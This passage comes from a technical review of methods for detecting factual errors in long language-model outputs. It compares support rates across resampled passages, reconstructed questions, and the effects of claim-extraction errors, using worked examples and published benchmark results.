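More importantly, they compared the fresh answers only with one another and left out the original claim. If a passage puts Ilves at Uppsala and the model answers "Lund" to every fresh question, the answers all agree, so their version rates the claim as reliable. The original method would at least separate Uppsala and Lund into two groups. Leaving out the claim matters most when the original passage got it wrong by chance and the model usually gives a different answer.

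### Reading the answers out of resampled passages

RELIC, an earlier interactive tool by Cheng and colleagues, reconstructs questions but does not put them to the language model. InstructGPT writes one question for each atomic claim, and a small question-answering model then searches the resampled passages for the words that answer it. For Marta Ilves's university, it would find Uppsala in S1 and S4, Lund in S2, Helsinki in S5 and nothing in S3. RELIC groups the answers by two-way entailment and displays each group with a bar showing how many passages contain an answer from that group.

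The gap in S3 remains because a search cannot find what the passage omits. But searching lets the tool show the sentence each answer came from, which was the main purpose. In interviews before building RELIC, Cheng and colleagues found that people did not want to rely on a confidence score alone and looked for supporting or conflicting text.

Bad questions also do less harm when a person is involved. A user can highlight any words in the passage, and RELIC proposes a question about them, which the user confirms before the search begins. In one session, a participant highlighted a phrase that credited the artist Don Featherstone with the pink plastic flamingo, and the tool proposed "What is Don Featherstone known for?" Like the question about Katherine Ryan's profession, this can have several right answers. An entropy score would treat them as conflicting, but a reader who sees them side by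 side can notice that they are compatible.

### Whether the model should see the earlier text

When the model answers a reconstructed question, Farquhar and colleagues show it the passage up to that point. This identifies "she" in "Which university did she attend?" and keeps the model from answering about a different person with the same name. Without the passage, every question has to make sense by itself, but extracted claims do not always include enough context for that. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found 13 that were correct but could not be understood without the surrounding text.

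The drawback is that the earlier text may contain a mistake. A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so it tends to continue in a way that fits that text. Suppose the model opens a biography by wrongly calling Marta Ilves a composer. If it is then asked what she studied, with that sentence in its context, it may well answer "music" three times. The entropy is then 0, although the answer depends on the mistaken opening. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* found that false sentences tend to follow other false sentences, which is consistent with this concern.

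*IUQ* (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification; Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) therefore shows the model the original prompt and the question, but nothing the model wrote earlier. The paper's clearest example is Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) wrote five biographies of Byrne. One described him as an Irish architect with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 claims extracted from it were false. Three of the five biographies supported the claim that Byrne is an Irish architect, which gives that claim a support rate of 0.6. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

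The example also shows a limit of this approach. The model named a medal for architecture all three times it was asked what award Byrne had received, although the prompt no longer included the false biography. Hiding the earlier text removes its influence, but can't remove a mistake that the model often makes without it. Some questions also contain the mistake, such as one about what Byrne's firm specialised in, which presupposes that there was a firm.

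### How IUQ combines questions with support rates

IUQ uses the fresh answers to adjust the support rate. The same model does all the work. It writes five long responses at temperature 1, splits them into claims, writes up to three questions per claim and answers them. It then estimates how far the answers contradict the claims made so far. If $C_{\le i}$ is the list of claims up to and including claim $c_i$, and X is the estimated degree of contradiction from 0 to 1, the *faithfulness* of the claim is

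$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X(A_q, C_{\le i})$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of questions about the claim. The model rated the three answers about Byrne's profession as contradicting the claim by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so F = 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17. The 0.5 belongs to the answer "He is an architect", which agrees with the claim that Byrne is an Irish architect. A rating of 0 would have been fairer and would have raised F to 0.33, so these estimates contain a good deal of noise.

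A false claim early in a passage can lead to others, so Fan and colleagues pass part of each claim's unfaithfulness on to the claims after it:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The constant λ sets how quickly the influence fades. If the influence halves with every claim, the false profession adds 0.83 to its own weight, 0.415 to the next claim's and about 0.21 to the one after. The second claim in the biography has an unfaithfulness of 0.60, so its weight is 0.60 + 0.415 = 1.015.

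The paper's last step defines the uncertainty of a claim as U = S × W, where S is the support rate. This is hard to take literally, because a claim that no response supports would have an uncertainty of 0, the best possible value. U does not work as a confidence score either, because a passage whose claims all match the fresh answers would get a confidence of 0 throughout. In their discussion of Rory Byrne, Fan and colleagues describe more sensible behaviour, in which low faithfulness reduces the weight of the support rate and so raises uncertainty. Their results presumably come from a score that works this way.

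The experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, on 50 subjects from the *FActScore* biographies and 50 from LongFact. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Score | *FActScore* | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy of the fresh answers | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Support rate | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ, answers checked against later claims | 0.846 | 0.731 |
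| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

IUQ's AUROC is higher than the support rate's by about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. IUQ scored higher for every model on both datasets, but the gain is small for the amount of extra questioning. For GPT-4o on biographies, the AUROC rose only from 0.732 to 0.748. GPT-4o's fresh answers seldom contradicted its biographies, with an average faithfulness of 0.93 compared with 0.68 for the Mistral model, so the extra questions added less information.

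The score based on fresh answers did much worse alone than the support rate did. It uses token probabilities and doesn't group answers by meaning, so it is not a test of semantic entropy. Still, its poor performance is consistent with the weak results Bouchard and colleagues got from questions about atomic claims. Fresh answers may be more useful as a supplement to resampled passages than as a replacement for them.

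Passing unfaithfulness on to later claims added little. In a comparison on four of the models, the support rate alone had a mean AUROC of 0.825 on biographies. Adjusting it by each claim's own faithfulness raised the mean to 0.849, and then passing unfaithfulness on to later claims raised it further to 0.856.

Fan and colleagues also tried to test their explanation that models invent details to fit what they have already written. They ran a version that checks the fresh answers against the claims that come after a given claim instead of those before it. This version did worse than IUQ for all six models on biographies and for five of the six on LongFact, and they conclude that the direction matters. But it still achieved more than 40% of IUQ's average gain over the support rate. It also left out the claim itself, which IUQ includes, so it may have done worse only because it lacked the most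 relevant comparison. They did not run the most direct test, asking the same questions with and without showing the model the earlier text.

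## How errors in claim extraction change the scores

Support rates and reconstructed questions both start from a list of claims, and neither method corrects errors in that list. If the extracting model drops the year of birth, the check misses any contradiction of it in the resampled passages. If the model adds a nationality that the original passage didn't give, the check scores it as if it were part of the text.

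The four claims in the Marta Ilves passage have support rates of 1.0 (born in Tartu), 1.0 (studied chemistry), 0.6 (born in 1931) and 0.4 (studied at Uppsala). The table below shows how the scores change when the list of claims changes but the original passage, the five resampled passages and the judge stay the same.

| Change to the list | Support rates | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
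| 1931 left out | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Uppsala left out | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| Two duplicates of fully supported claims added | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| Place and year of birth merged | 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| "She was Swedish" added | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The average ranges from 0.60 to 0.87 for the same text and evidence. Scores for individual claims vary less, because a correctly extracted claim keeps its score regardless of the other claims on the list. Missing, distorted and invented claims are therefore the main concern for someone who reads the claims one by one, while duplicates matter much more to someone who relies on the average.

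### What each kind of error does

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases in which a fact-checking system judged a text correctly as a whole but misjudged it after splitting it into claims. They sorted the extraction errors into omissions, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. Their system checked claims against search results, but the same errors affect checks that compare claims across samples.

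Entailment between claims predicts most of the effects on support rates. If claim A entails claim B, then any passage that entails A also entails B, so a consistent judge will give B at least as high a support rate as A. Removing a detail from a claim can therefore raise its rate but not lower it, and adding a detail has the opposite effect.

Omitted claims get no support rate and no questions, so a reader may take the lack of a warning as a good sign. Sometimes the extraction omits only the link between two facts. A blog post about Microsoft's extraction system, *Claimify*, gives the example of a text that said inflation in Argentina had made the currency plunge. A simple extraction prompt produced a claim that the currency had plunged but left out the cause. If the resampled passages agreed on the fall but gave different causes, the list of claims would not show the disagreement.

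An invented claim causes the opposite problem. Suppose the extracting model infers from Uppsala that Ilves was Swedish. None of the resampled passages mentions a nationality, so the claim's support rate is 0, and the biography scores worse because of a mistake in the list of claims. If the model that wrote the biography answers "Estonian" three times when asked for her nationality, the claim's entropy is 0.562 nats. An invented claim that is true and well known could instead get an entropy of 0, which would make the passage score better because of a fact it doesn't contain.

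Hu and colleagues also list vague references such as "this event" and incomplete names. Like leftover pronouns, these probably do less harm in a sampling check than in a web search, because the resampled passages all answer the same prompt.

Dropping a condition from a claim can raise its entropy without lowering its support rate. Suppose a biography states that Ilves taught at Lund during a sabbatical from Uppsala, but the claim list contains only "Ilves taught at Lund". Resampled passages that mention the sabbatical still entail the shorter claim, so its support rate does not fall. But the question "Where did Ilves teach?" might get the correct answer "Uppsala" three times. The claim about Lund, which is also true, would then form its own group, and the entropy across the groups would be 0.562.

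Dropping a qualifier such as "reportedly" makes a claim stronger, so it tends to lower the support rate. In another of Microsoft's examples, a text reported the U.N.'s finding that contaminated water had made many residents of Derna, Libya, ill. One extracted claim omitted the U.N. and presented the finding as fact.

Suppose the original passage and four of five resampled passages say that Ilves "reportedly" studied at Uppsala, and the fifth resampled passage names no university. If the extracted claim omits "reportedly" and reads "Ilves studied at Uppsala", a strict judge would give it a support rate of 0 and a lenient judge would give it 0.8. Short answers to "Which university did she attend?" will rarely include "reportedly", so the entropy of those answers could well be 0. None of these scores shows that the model was consistently cautious.

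A claim that is too coarse can hide agreement between samples, just as a sentence score can. "Marta Ilves was born in Tartu in 1931" has a support rate of 3/5, even though the samples agree on Tartu. With a strict judge, merging two claims can also lower the support rate below that of either claim alone. "Ilves was born in 1931 and studied at Uppsala" has a support rate of 1/5, because only S1 supports both parts.

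Judges can be lenient, though. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its checker tended to accept multi-part claims on evidence for only some of the parts. A judge that does this would accept S2 and S4, which give the same city but a different year, and score the merged birth claim 5/5. That is arguably worse than 3/5, since the year is the detail that needs checking. With reconstructed questions, the merged claim has the dilution problem instead.

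Splitting a passage too finely produces claims that are hardly worth checking. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show how a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags could be split all the way down to "California exists". Such claims will get high support rates almost regardless of how accurate the passage is.

Splitting a sentence into small claims can turn a true statement into a false one. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence describing cars and trucks together as the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. "Trucks are the largest source" does not follow from it. Even if every resampled passage repeated the original statement, a strict judge would give the claim about trucks a support rate of 0. Small claims also tend to produce questions with several right answers, as happened with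 Katherine Ryan's professions.

Duplicate claims don't change the ranking of the other claims, but they pull the average score towards the scores of the repeated claims. They also cost money, because in the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues each extra copy of a claim takes two model calls to write questions and up to 18 to answer them.

### How often extracting models make these errors

Metropolitansky and Larson tested four claim extractors, all run with GPT-4o, on 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot had written to a wide range of questions. They compared VeriScore, SAFE, their own Claimify, and DnD, which splits sentences and adds missing context in a single prompt.

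GPT-4o also did the grading, with separate prompts. It checked whether the source sentence, its context and the question together entailed each claim. To find omissions, it broke every sentence into small pieces of information, labelled each piece as verifiable or not, and checked which pieces the claims covered. The table gives percentages.

| Extractor | Claims that the source entails | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details kept out |
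|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 |

VeriScore almost never added anything, but it missed 44% of the verifiable details, so a sampling check built on its lists would not score them. DnD missed the fewest, but one in nine of its claims was unsupported, and it included a lot of opinion and advice. Claimify looks like the best compromise, although the test comes from Claimify's designers, who reviewed a sample of the coverage labels by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

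Unsupported claims most often came from outside knowledge or invalid inferences. One claim referred to "NASA's Curiosity rover" when the text had not mentioned NASA. The addition is true, but a strict judge would not count a resampled passage as support for the claim if it described the rover without naming NASA.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often context lost in extraction changes a claim's verdict. They had GPT-4o rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web separately for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and search engine. Some probably differed because the two searches found different pages. The extractors varied less on this measure than on omissions, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much each one omits and invents.

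Other studies found fewer problems. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 randomly chosen pieces of text and the claims extracted from them. Eleven had a problem: five slight changes of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved references and one uninformative claim. None omitted or invented information.

People and models also disagree about how to split sentences into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more in 48 of these cases and fewer in 18. Not all of these differences are errors, since both lists may be reasonable.

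Farquhar and colleagues agreed with all the lists of claims extracted from their 21 biographies, but their task was easier. Each text was short and about one person, and the claims were long enough to keep much of their context. There was also no target size for claims, so a coarse claim did not count as a mistake. The sample was small too, and even if 13% of such lists contained an error, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 21 lists. Their result shows that extraction can work well on simple biographies, but it is weak evidence about long answers with bullet points, conditions and attributed opinions.

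### How far the errors move a result

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran seven extractors on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. They measured accuracy with the *FActScore* method, as the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

Across extractors, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average accuracy from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest accuracy came from an extractor based on grammatical parsing, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". The other extractors averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%. The extractors with the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0%, so splitting text into more claims does not by itself raise or lower accuracy.

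Small shifts in the scores still changed a ranking. With six of the seven extractors, the biographies by Alpaca 65B scored 3 to 5 points higher than those by InstructGPT. With the seventh, InstructGPT's biographies scored 0.4 points higher.

The worked examples in the prompt seemed to influence the lists of claims more than the instructions did. Wanner and colleagues wrote new examples in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. These examples produced the most claims supported by the original sentence, 42.3 per biography. Wanner and colleagues use this count to measure how good an extractor is, but an extractor could also raise it by repeating claims.

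Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tested how far repetition and trivia can inflate a score. They trained two models to write biographies full of obvious statements. One was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its biographies scored 82.2% on *FActScore*, while normal biographies from Mistral 7B, a far more capable model, scored 54.0%.

In another experiment, they altered about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies to make them false, then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones. Such padding would inflate an average support rate whether it came from the text, as it did here, or from the extractor.

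Hu and colleagues studied the effect on the verdict for a whole text. They split each text into claims, collected evidence for every claim, and had a checking model score each claim from 0 to 1. They labelled the text as supported if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts. Random guessing would score 50%. WICE contains claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers from ChatGPT.

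| Dataset and checking model | Not split | VeriScore's claims | *FActScore*'s claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| WICE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WICE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Splitting helped in some rows and hurt badly in others. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Short claims are easier to check, but each extra claim adds a chance of error in extraction, search or judgement. A strong checking model gains little from easier claims, so the added errors can outweigh the benefit.

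They also varied the number of claims directly, using texts of one to nine sentences. For single-sentence texts, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

The harmonic mean may account for part of the damage, because a single low score reduces it sharply. If eight claims score 0.9 and a ninth gets 0.05 by mistake, the harmonic mean is 0.31 and the text fails, although the ordinary average is 0.81. A tool that shows readers each claim's support rate would give one false alarm instead of wrongly failing the whole text.

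*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of the checking models in the table, also reports no consistent gain from splitting. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, and checking cost two to four times as much. But these results concern a single verdict per text, so they don't measure the benefit of knowing which detail is wrong.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting text into claims helped only when each claim came with evidence selected for it. When all the claims shared the same evidence, splitting could do worse than leaving the text whole. Support rates mostly resemble the shared-evidence case, since the judge reads the same resampled passages for every claim. Liu and Wu's procedure is closer to selecting evidence for each claim, because it first picks out the most relevant parts of a resampled passage.

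The effects can also be small. When the *VetScore* review corrected the faulty lists by hand and reran the rest of the system, the scores moved by an average of 0.07 for the affected texts and 0.006 across all 120.

All of these experiments compared claims with Wikipedia, search results or other documents. The rates of omission and invention should carry over to sampling checks that use the same extractors on similar text, because extraction happens before the methods diverge. The changes in accuracy are less likely to carry over. A sampling check has no search errors, but some resampled passages leave out true details, and the judge compares claims with another generated text. Hu and colleagues say they did not test systems that turn claims into questions.

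Researchers do not seem to have changed only the extractor while keeping the original passages, resampled passages and scoring rule fixed, which would test its effect directly. The closest results compare units of different sizes. For instance, Zhang and colleagues got better correlations when they split one side of the comparison into atomic facts instead of sentences. Such comparisons do not measure how much an atomic score depends on which model or prompt produced the facts.

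Comparing claim extractors by AUROC would need care, because the score depends on which claims are on the list. Suppose a list has one false claim with a support rate of 0.4 and two true claims with rates of 1.0 and 0.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If an extractor added two trivial true claims, each with a rate of 1.0, the AUROC would rise to 0.75, although the ranking of the original claims would not change. A fairer comparison would map each extractor's scores back to the words of the original passage and measure accuracy there.

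### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to discard any claim that the original text does not support, as Wanner and colleagues recommend. This takes one extra check per claim, and it removed an average of 1.2 of the 43.5 claims in their finest-grained lists. It can't restore anything the extractor left out.

Filtering claims had a surprisingly large effect on some scores. For ChatGPT's biographies, split with the *FActScore* prompt, it raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 59.9%, although it removed only 0.6 of 33 claims per biography. If every claim counted equally, that could have added only about one point. The effect was probably larger because the score averages over biographies, and the data included refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information". A refusal that yields one or two absurd claims counts as a whole biography with zero accuracy. Removing refusals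 before extraction seems sensible for a sampling check too.

The filter needs enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson tried an NLI model as the filter and compared its labels with their own for 80 claims. The labels differed on 32 claims when the model was given only the source sentence and on 12 when it was also given the context and the question. Labels from a prompted GPT-4o differed from theirs on five. In one case the NLI model got wrong, the sentence began "However, it was not implemented", and the claim correctly replaced "it" with the name of a programming language. The model labelled the pair as neutral because the sentence alone didn't contain the name. A filter that used only the source sentence would reject claims because they had been properly decontextualised.

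Each detail added to a claim for context is one more thing to check. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, therefore propose that a good claim should be understandable alone and contain as little information as possible beyond what that requires. They found that claims written this way balanced brevity and checking accuracy when the subject was ambiguous.

Adding an identifying detail to a claim can change its support rate. "Marta Ilves studied at Uppsala" has a rate of 0.4. "Marta Ilves, who was born in Tartu, studied at Uppsala" also gets 0.4, because both of the passages that mention Uppsala mention Tartu. Identifying her as "born in 1931" instead lowers the rate to 0.2, because S4, one of those two passages, gives a different year. Disagreement about her birth year then lowers the rate for a claim about her university. When the resampled passages are clearly about the same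 person, using the name alone is safer.

Metropolitansky and Larson add that the *Molecular Facts* method uses the rewriting model's knowledge to tell people with the same name apart. This risks adding a false detail to a true claim. Claimify takes context only from the question and the surrounding text, and it puts inferred details in square brackets so readers can see them.

Another option is to keep the context separate from the claim. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes a conflict between splitting, which isolates a fact, and decontextualisation, which adds other facts back. The expanded claim doesn't indicate which of its facts the checker should verify. The paper's method gives the checker both the claim and its context, with instructions to verify only the claim.

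In a sampling check, the prompt could likewise give the judge "Ilves studied at Uppsala" as the claim and the fuller sentence as background. The uncertain year would then no longer count against the university claim. However, the prompts would be longer, and the judge might treat the background, which comes from the original passage, as evidence. It could then find support for Uppsala in a resampled passage that never mentions it.

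*Core* removes duplicates and trivia before checking. It uses an NLI model to find pairs in which one claim entails the other and keeps at most one claim from each pair. Among the possible selections, it chooses the one with the greatest total weight, where the weight of a claim c is

$$w(c) = -\ln P(c \mid H)$$

Here H is a set of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "Marta Ilves is a person", and P is another model's estimate of how likely c is, given those statements. An obvious claim has a probability near 1, so its weight is near 0. With *Core*, the *FActScore* of GPT-2's trivial biographies dropped from 82.2% to 0.7%, while the score of Mistral's normal biographies dropped by only 4.4 points.

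Comparing every claim in a list of 25 with every other one in both directions takes 600 comparisons. Comparing the same claims with ten resampled passages takes only 250, although a small NLI model can make the 600 comparisons with little compute. *Core* may also undo useful splitting. Given "studied chemistry", "studied at Uppsala" and "studied chemistry at Uppsala", it keeps either the third claim or the first two, whichever have the greater total weight. If it keeps the third, the support rate is 0.4 and the results no longer show the agreement about chemistry.

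Systems can also adjust the size of claims during checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a policy, using feedback from the checking model, to decide whether to split each claim again. Hu and colleagues instead had a model look for their four kinds of error and revise the list of claims. On FELM, with GPT-4o-mini as the checking model, this raised accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with *FActScore*'s claims but only from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's, apparently because a poor list leaves more to fix. The first method requires training, and the second adds model calls for every text.

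If Claimify predicts that a group of readers would not be likely to agree on what a sentence means, given the question and the context, it labels the sentence as impossible to disambiguate and extracts nothing from it. This avoids testing a claim that the writer may not have made, but it can discard clear claims along with unclear ones. The sentence about contaminated water in Derna ended with a phrase about the need for better water management. Claimify could not determine whether this was the U.N.'s view or the writer's, so it dropped the whole sentence, including the checkable statement that the water had made people ill.

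Declined sentences were rare in the Copilot answers. Metropolitansky and Larson left declined and malformed sentences out of their coverage figures. Together these made up 9% of all sentences, and malformed ones accounted for about 8 of those 9 points. However, Claimify's caution takes a fair amount of computation. It calls the model three times to check whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, three times to check whether it is ambiguous, and once to extract the claims, so a sentence that passes every stage takes seven calls. A sampling tool that used Claimify would also have to mark declined sentences as unchecked, because readers could easily assume that a sentence without a warning had passed.

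## Comparing the methods on accuracy and cost

Researchers usually test a new method on their own passages against a few other methods, so figures from separate papers rarely measure the same thing. Bouchard and colleagues ran most of the methods on the same passages with the same labels. Support rates ranked at or near the top for accuracy, and they are among the methods that need less compute.

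### One benchmark for several kinds of score

Five models released in 2024 and 2025 wrote the passages: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. One dataset has 500 prompts for biographies, and the other has 400 prompts for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each of these four categories covers the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, every model wrote an original passage and ten resampled ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every sentence and claim by reading the subject's Wikipedia article.

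The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models. Most rows cover several formulas, and the figure for each model comes from whichever formula did best.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support rates | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Graph scores for claims | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 |
| Questions about atomic claims | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |
| The model's own confidence in each claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
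| Sentences against whole passages | 0.652–0.716 | 0.565–0.670 |
| Sentences against their closest match | 0.615–0.696 | 0.573–0.669 |
| Questions about sentences | 0.646–0.690 | 0.549–0.633 |

Support rates beat questions about the same claims for every model on both datasets, by 0.08 to 0.16. The graph scores beat support rates in most cases, but always by less than 0.01. Picking the best of five graph formulas after seeing the results could produce a lead that small. Support rates also had the highest AUC-PR for finding true claims in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On the biographies, their AUC-PR was 0.85 to 0.90, where chance is 0.65 to 0.79.

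Every kind of score did worse on science and geography than on biographies, although the models were about as accurate on both. The science and geography passages were longer (132 to 156 words, compared with 80 to 96), which may have made them harder for the NLI model to compare, though Bouchard and colleagues did not test this.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026; UQ stands for uncertainty quantification) reports similar accuracy on other subjects. Four of the same models wrote about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms, and support rates had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72. The two studies share two researchers and a grading model, so they are not fully independent.

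The grading instructions may favour support rates. The grader must reject any claim that the Wikipedia article doesn't contain, even if it is true. If a true detail is too minor for Wikipedia, few resampled passages will probably mention it either. Its low support rate would then be counted as a correctly detected error, although it is a false alarm.

The benchmark also compared three ways of turning NLI output into a support score. Averaging the probability of entailment did best in all ten combinations, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies. Dropping the neutral class, as SelfCheckGPT's NLI version and LUQ do, came second (0.68 to 0.79), and counting the absence of contradiction as support came last (0.63 to 0.73). Keeping the neutral class also raised the AUROC of sentence scores on the biographies by 0.02 to 0.04, and it takes no extra computation.

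Using three resampled passages instead of one raised the AUROC of support rates by about 0.05 to 0.07. Using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

### What these AUROCs mean in practice

A system can use claim scores to delete the least supported claims and have a model rewrite the passage from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

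Of every 100 claims, about 72 were true at the start. After filtering, 50 remained, of which about 45 were true. The filter removed 23 of the 28 false claims, but also 27 true ones. That may be acceptable for a short summary, but a reader who wanted a full biography would lose a lot of accurate information. The researchers also warn that the rewritten text sounds more certain than the original, because it omits the doubtful claims without marking where they were.

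A tool that flags or deletes claims needs a cut-off, and setting one requires labelled examples. Bouchard and colleagues used Llama 4's passages to test whether a cut-off tuned on one dataset works on the other. F1 fell by at most 0.028 for claim scores, and they conclude that cut-offs carry over well.

The F1 scores are close to those of a rule that accepts every claim. About 69% of the claims in Llama 4's biographies were true, so that rule has a precision of 0.69, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81. Support rates had an F1 of 0.840 with a cut-off tuned on biographies and 0.812 with one tuned on the other dataset, so the second cut-off was no better than accepting everything. On science and geography, even the cut-off tuned on that dataset had an F1 of only 0.844, while accepting every claim would give about 0.85. F1 is probably a poor target here, since it rewards accepting true claims more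 than catching false ones.

### Comparing sentence scores with claim scores

The AUROCs for claims and sentences in the benchmark table measure different tasks, so the higher values for claims don't mean that scoring claims works better. A sentence counts as false if any part of it is false. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were true but only 46% of the sentences were. Many of the false sentences must have been mostly right, which makes them hard to tell from true ones.

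The Marta Ilves passage can show how much the unit matters. Suppose she studied at Lund, which makes the claim about Uppsala false, and that the other three claims in the sentence are true. Only one of the five resampled passages supports the whole sentence, a rate of 0.2. Suppose also that a second sentence contains two claims, both true, and that the same three resampled passages support both.

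The false sentence has a support rate of 0.2 and the true one 0.6, so sentence scoring has an AUROC of 1. But if each claim takes the score of its sentence, the false claim and the three true claims beside it all get 0.2, and only the two true claims in the second sentence rank higher. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (2 + 1.5)/5 = 0.7. Scoring each claim separately would give the false claim, Uppsala, 0.4 and every true claim at least 0.6, for an AUROC of 1.

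A fair comparison would score the same units with both methods. Bouchard and colleagues averaged claim scores and sentence scores over whole passages, then correlated the averages with the passages' accuracy. On the biographies, the correlations were 0.56 to 0.73 for the support rates of claims and 0.25 to 0.50 for the same formula applied to sentences. They did not compare the methods on individual claims by giving each claim the score of its sentence.

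Even this comparison may not be on equal terms. The accuracy figure is an average of the unit labels, so the sentence scores may have been compared with the share of true sentences and the claim scores with the share of true claims. Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ and LUQ-atomic against the same accuracy figure, and splitting into claims improved the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.06. Bouchard and colleagues got gaps of 0.07 to 0.34 with the same two formulas. The models and prompts also differed between the two studies, but the smaller gap from Zhang and colleagues is probably better evidence of how much splitting improves a passage score.

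The ranking for whole passages partly reversed on the second dataset. On science and geography, average support rates had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.50. Counting the absence of contradiction gave higher correlations, from 0.34 to 0.58. Asking questions about claims and checking whether the answers contradicted one another gave 0.37 to 0.61. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging may compound the noise in the weaker claim scores.

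Omissions could also be part of the explanation. A model that can state many facts about iron may include different true ones in each sample, which lowers the average support rate without creating contradictions. However, for four of the five models, the samples on science and geography varied less than the biographies, measured by the ratio of distinct claims across samples to claims in the original passage. Whatever the cause, a support rate that works for ranking claims isn't always a good way to rank passages.

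### Why reconstructed questions did well in one study and badly in another

Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy over reconstructed questions clearly outperformed their baselines on biographies. Two years later, questions about atomic claims had the lowest AUROCs of the benchmark's three sampling methods for claims. These results don't necessarily conflict, because their 2024 test did not include SelfCheckGPT or support rates. Using questions could be more accurate than asking a model to judge its own claims, but less accurate than counting support in resampled passages.

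But the 2026 results were also poor in absolute terms. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.63 on the biographies and 0.54 to 0.57 on science and geography. On the science and geography dataset, asking the model how confident it was in each claim worked better than the question-based method for all five models. In 2024, asking GPT-4 about its own claims had worked much worse than semantic entropy. The answer format may explain some of this difference. The 2024 prompt allowed only yes or no, which left many claims tied, while the 2026 prompt offered six levels of confidence.

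The two procedures for asking questions also differed in several ways.

| Difference | 2024 | 2026 | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score computed from the answers | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy and four others | Yes |
| Size of a claim | About 10 words | About 4 words | Only indirectly |
| Questions per claim | 6 | 1 | No |
| Original claim grouped with the answers | Yes | No | No |
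| Rule for grouping answers | One-way entailment, no contradiction | Two-way entailment | No |

The choice of formula does not explain the poor results. Bouchard and colleagues scored the same answers using semantic entropy, exact matches, absence of contradiction and two similarity measures. The best and worst formulas differed by at most about 0.06 for any one model, and even the best stayed well below support rates.

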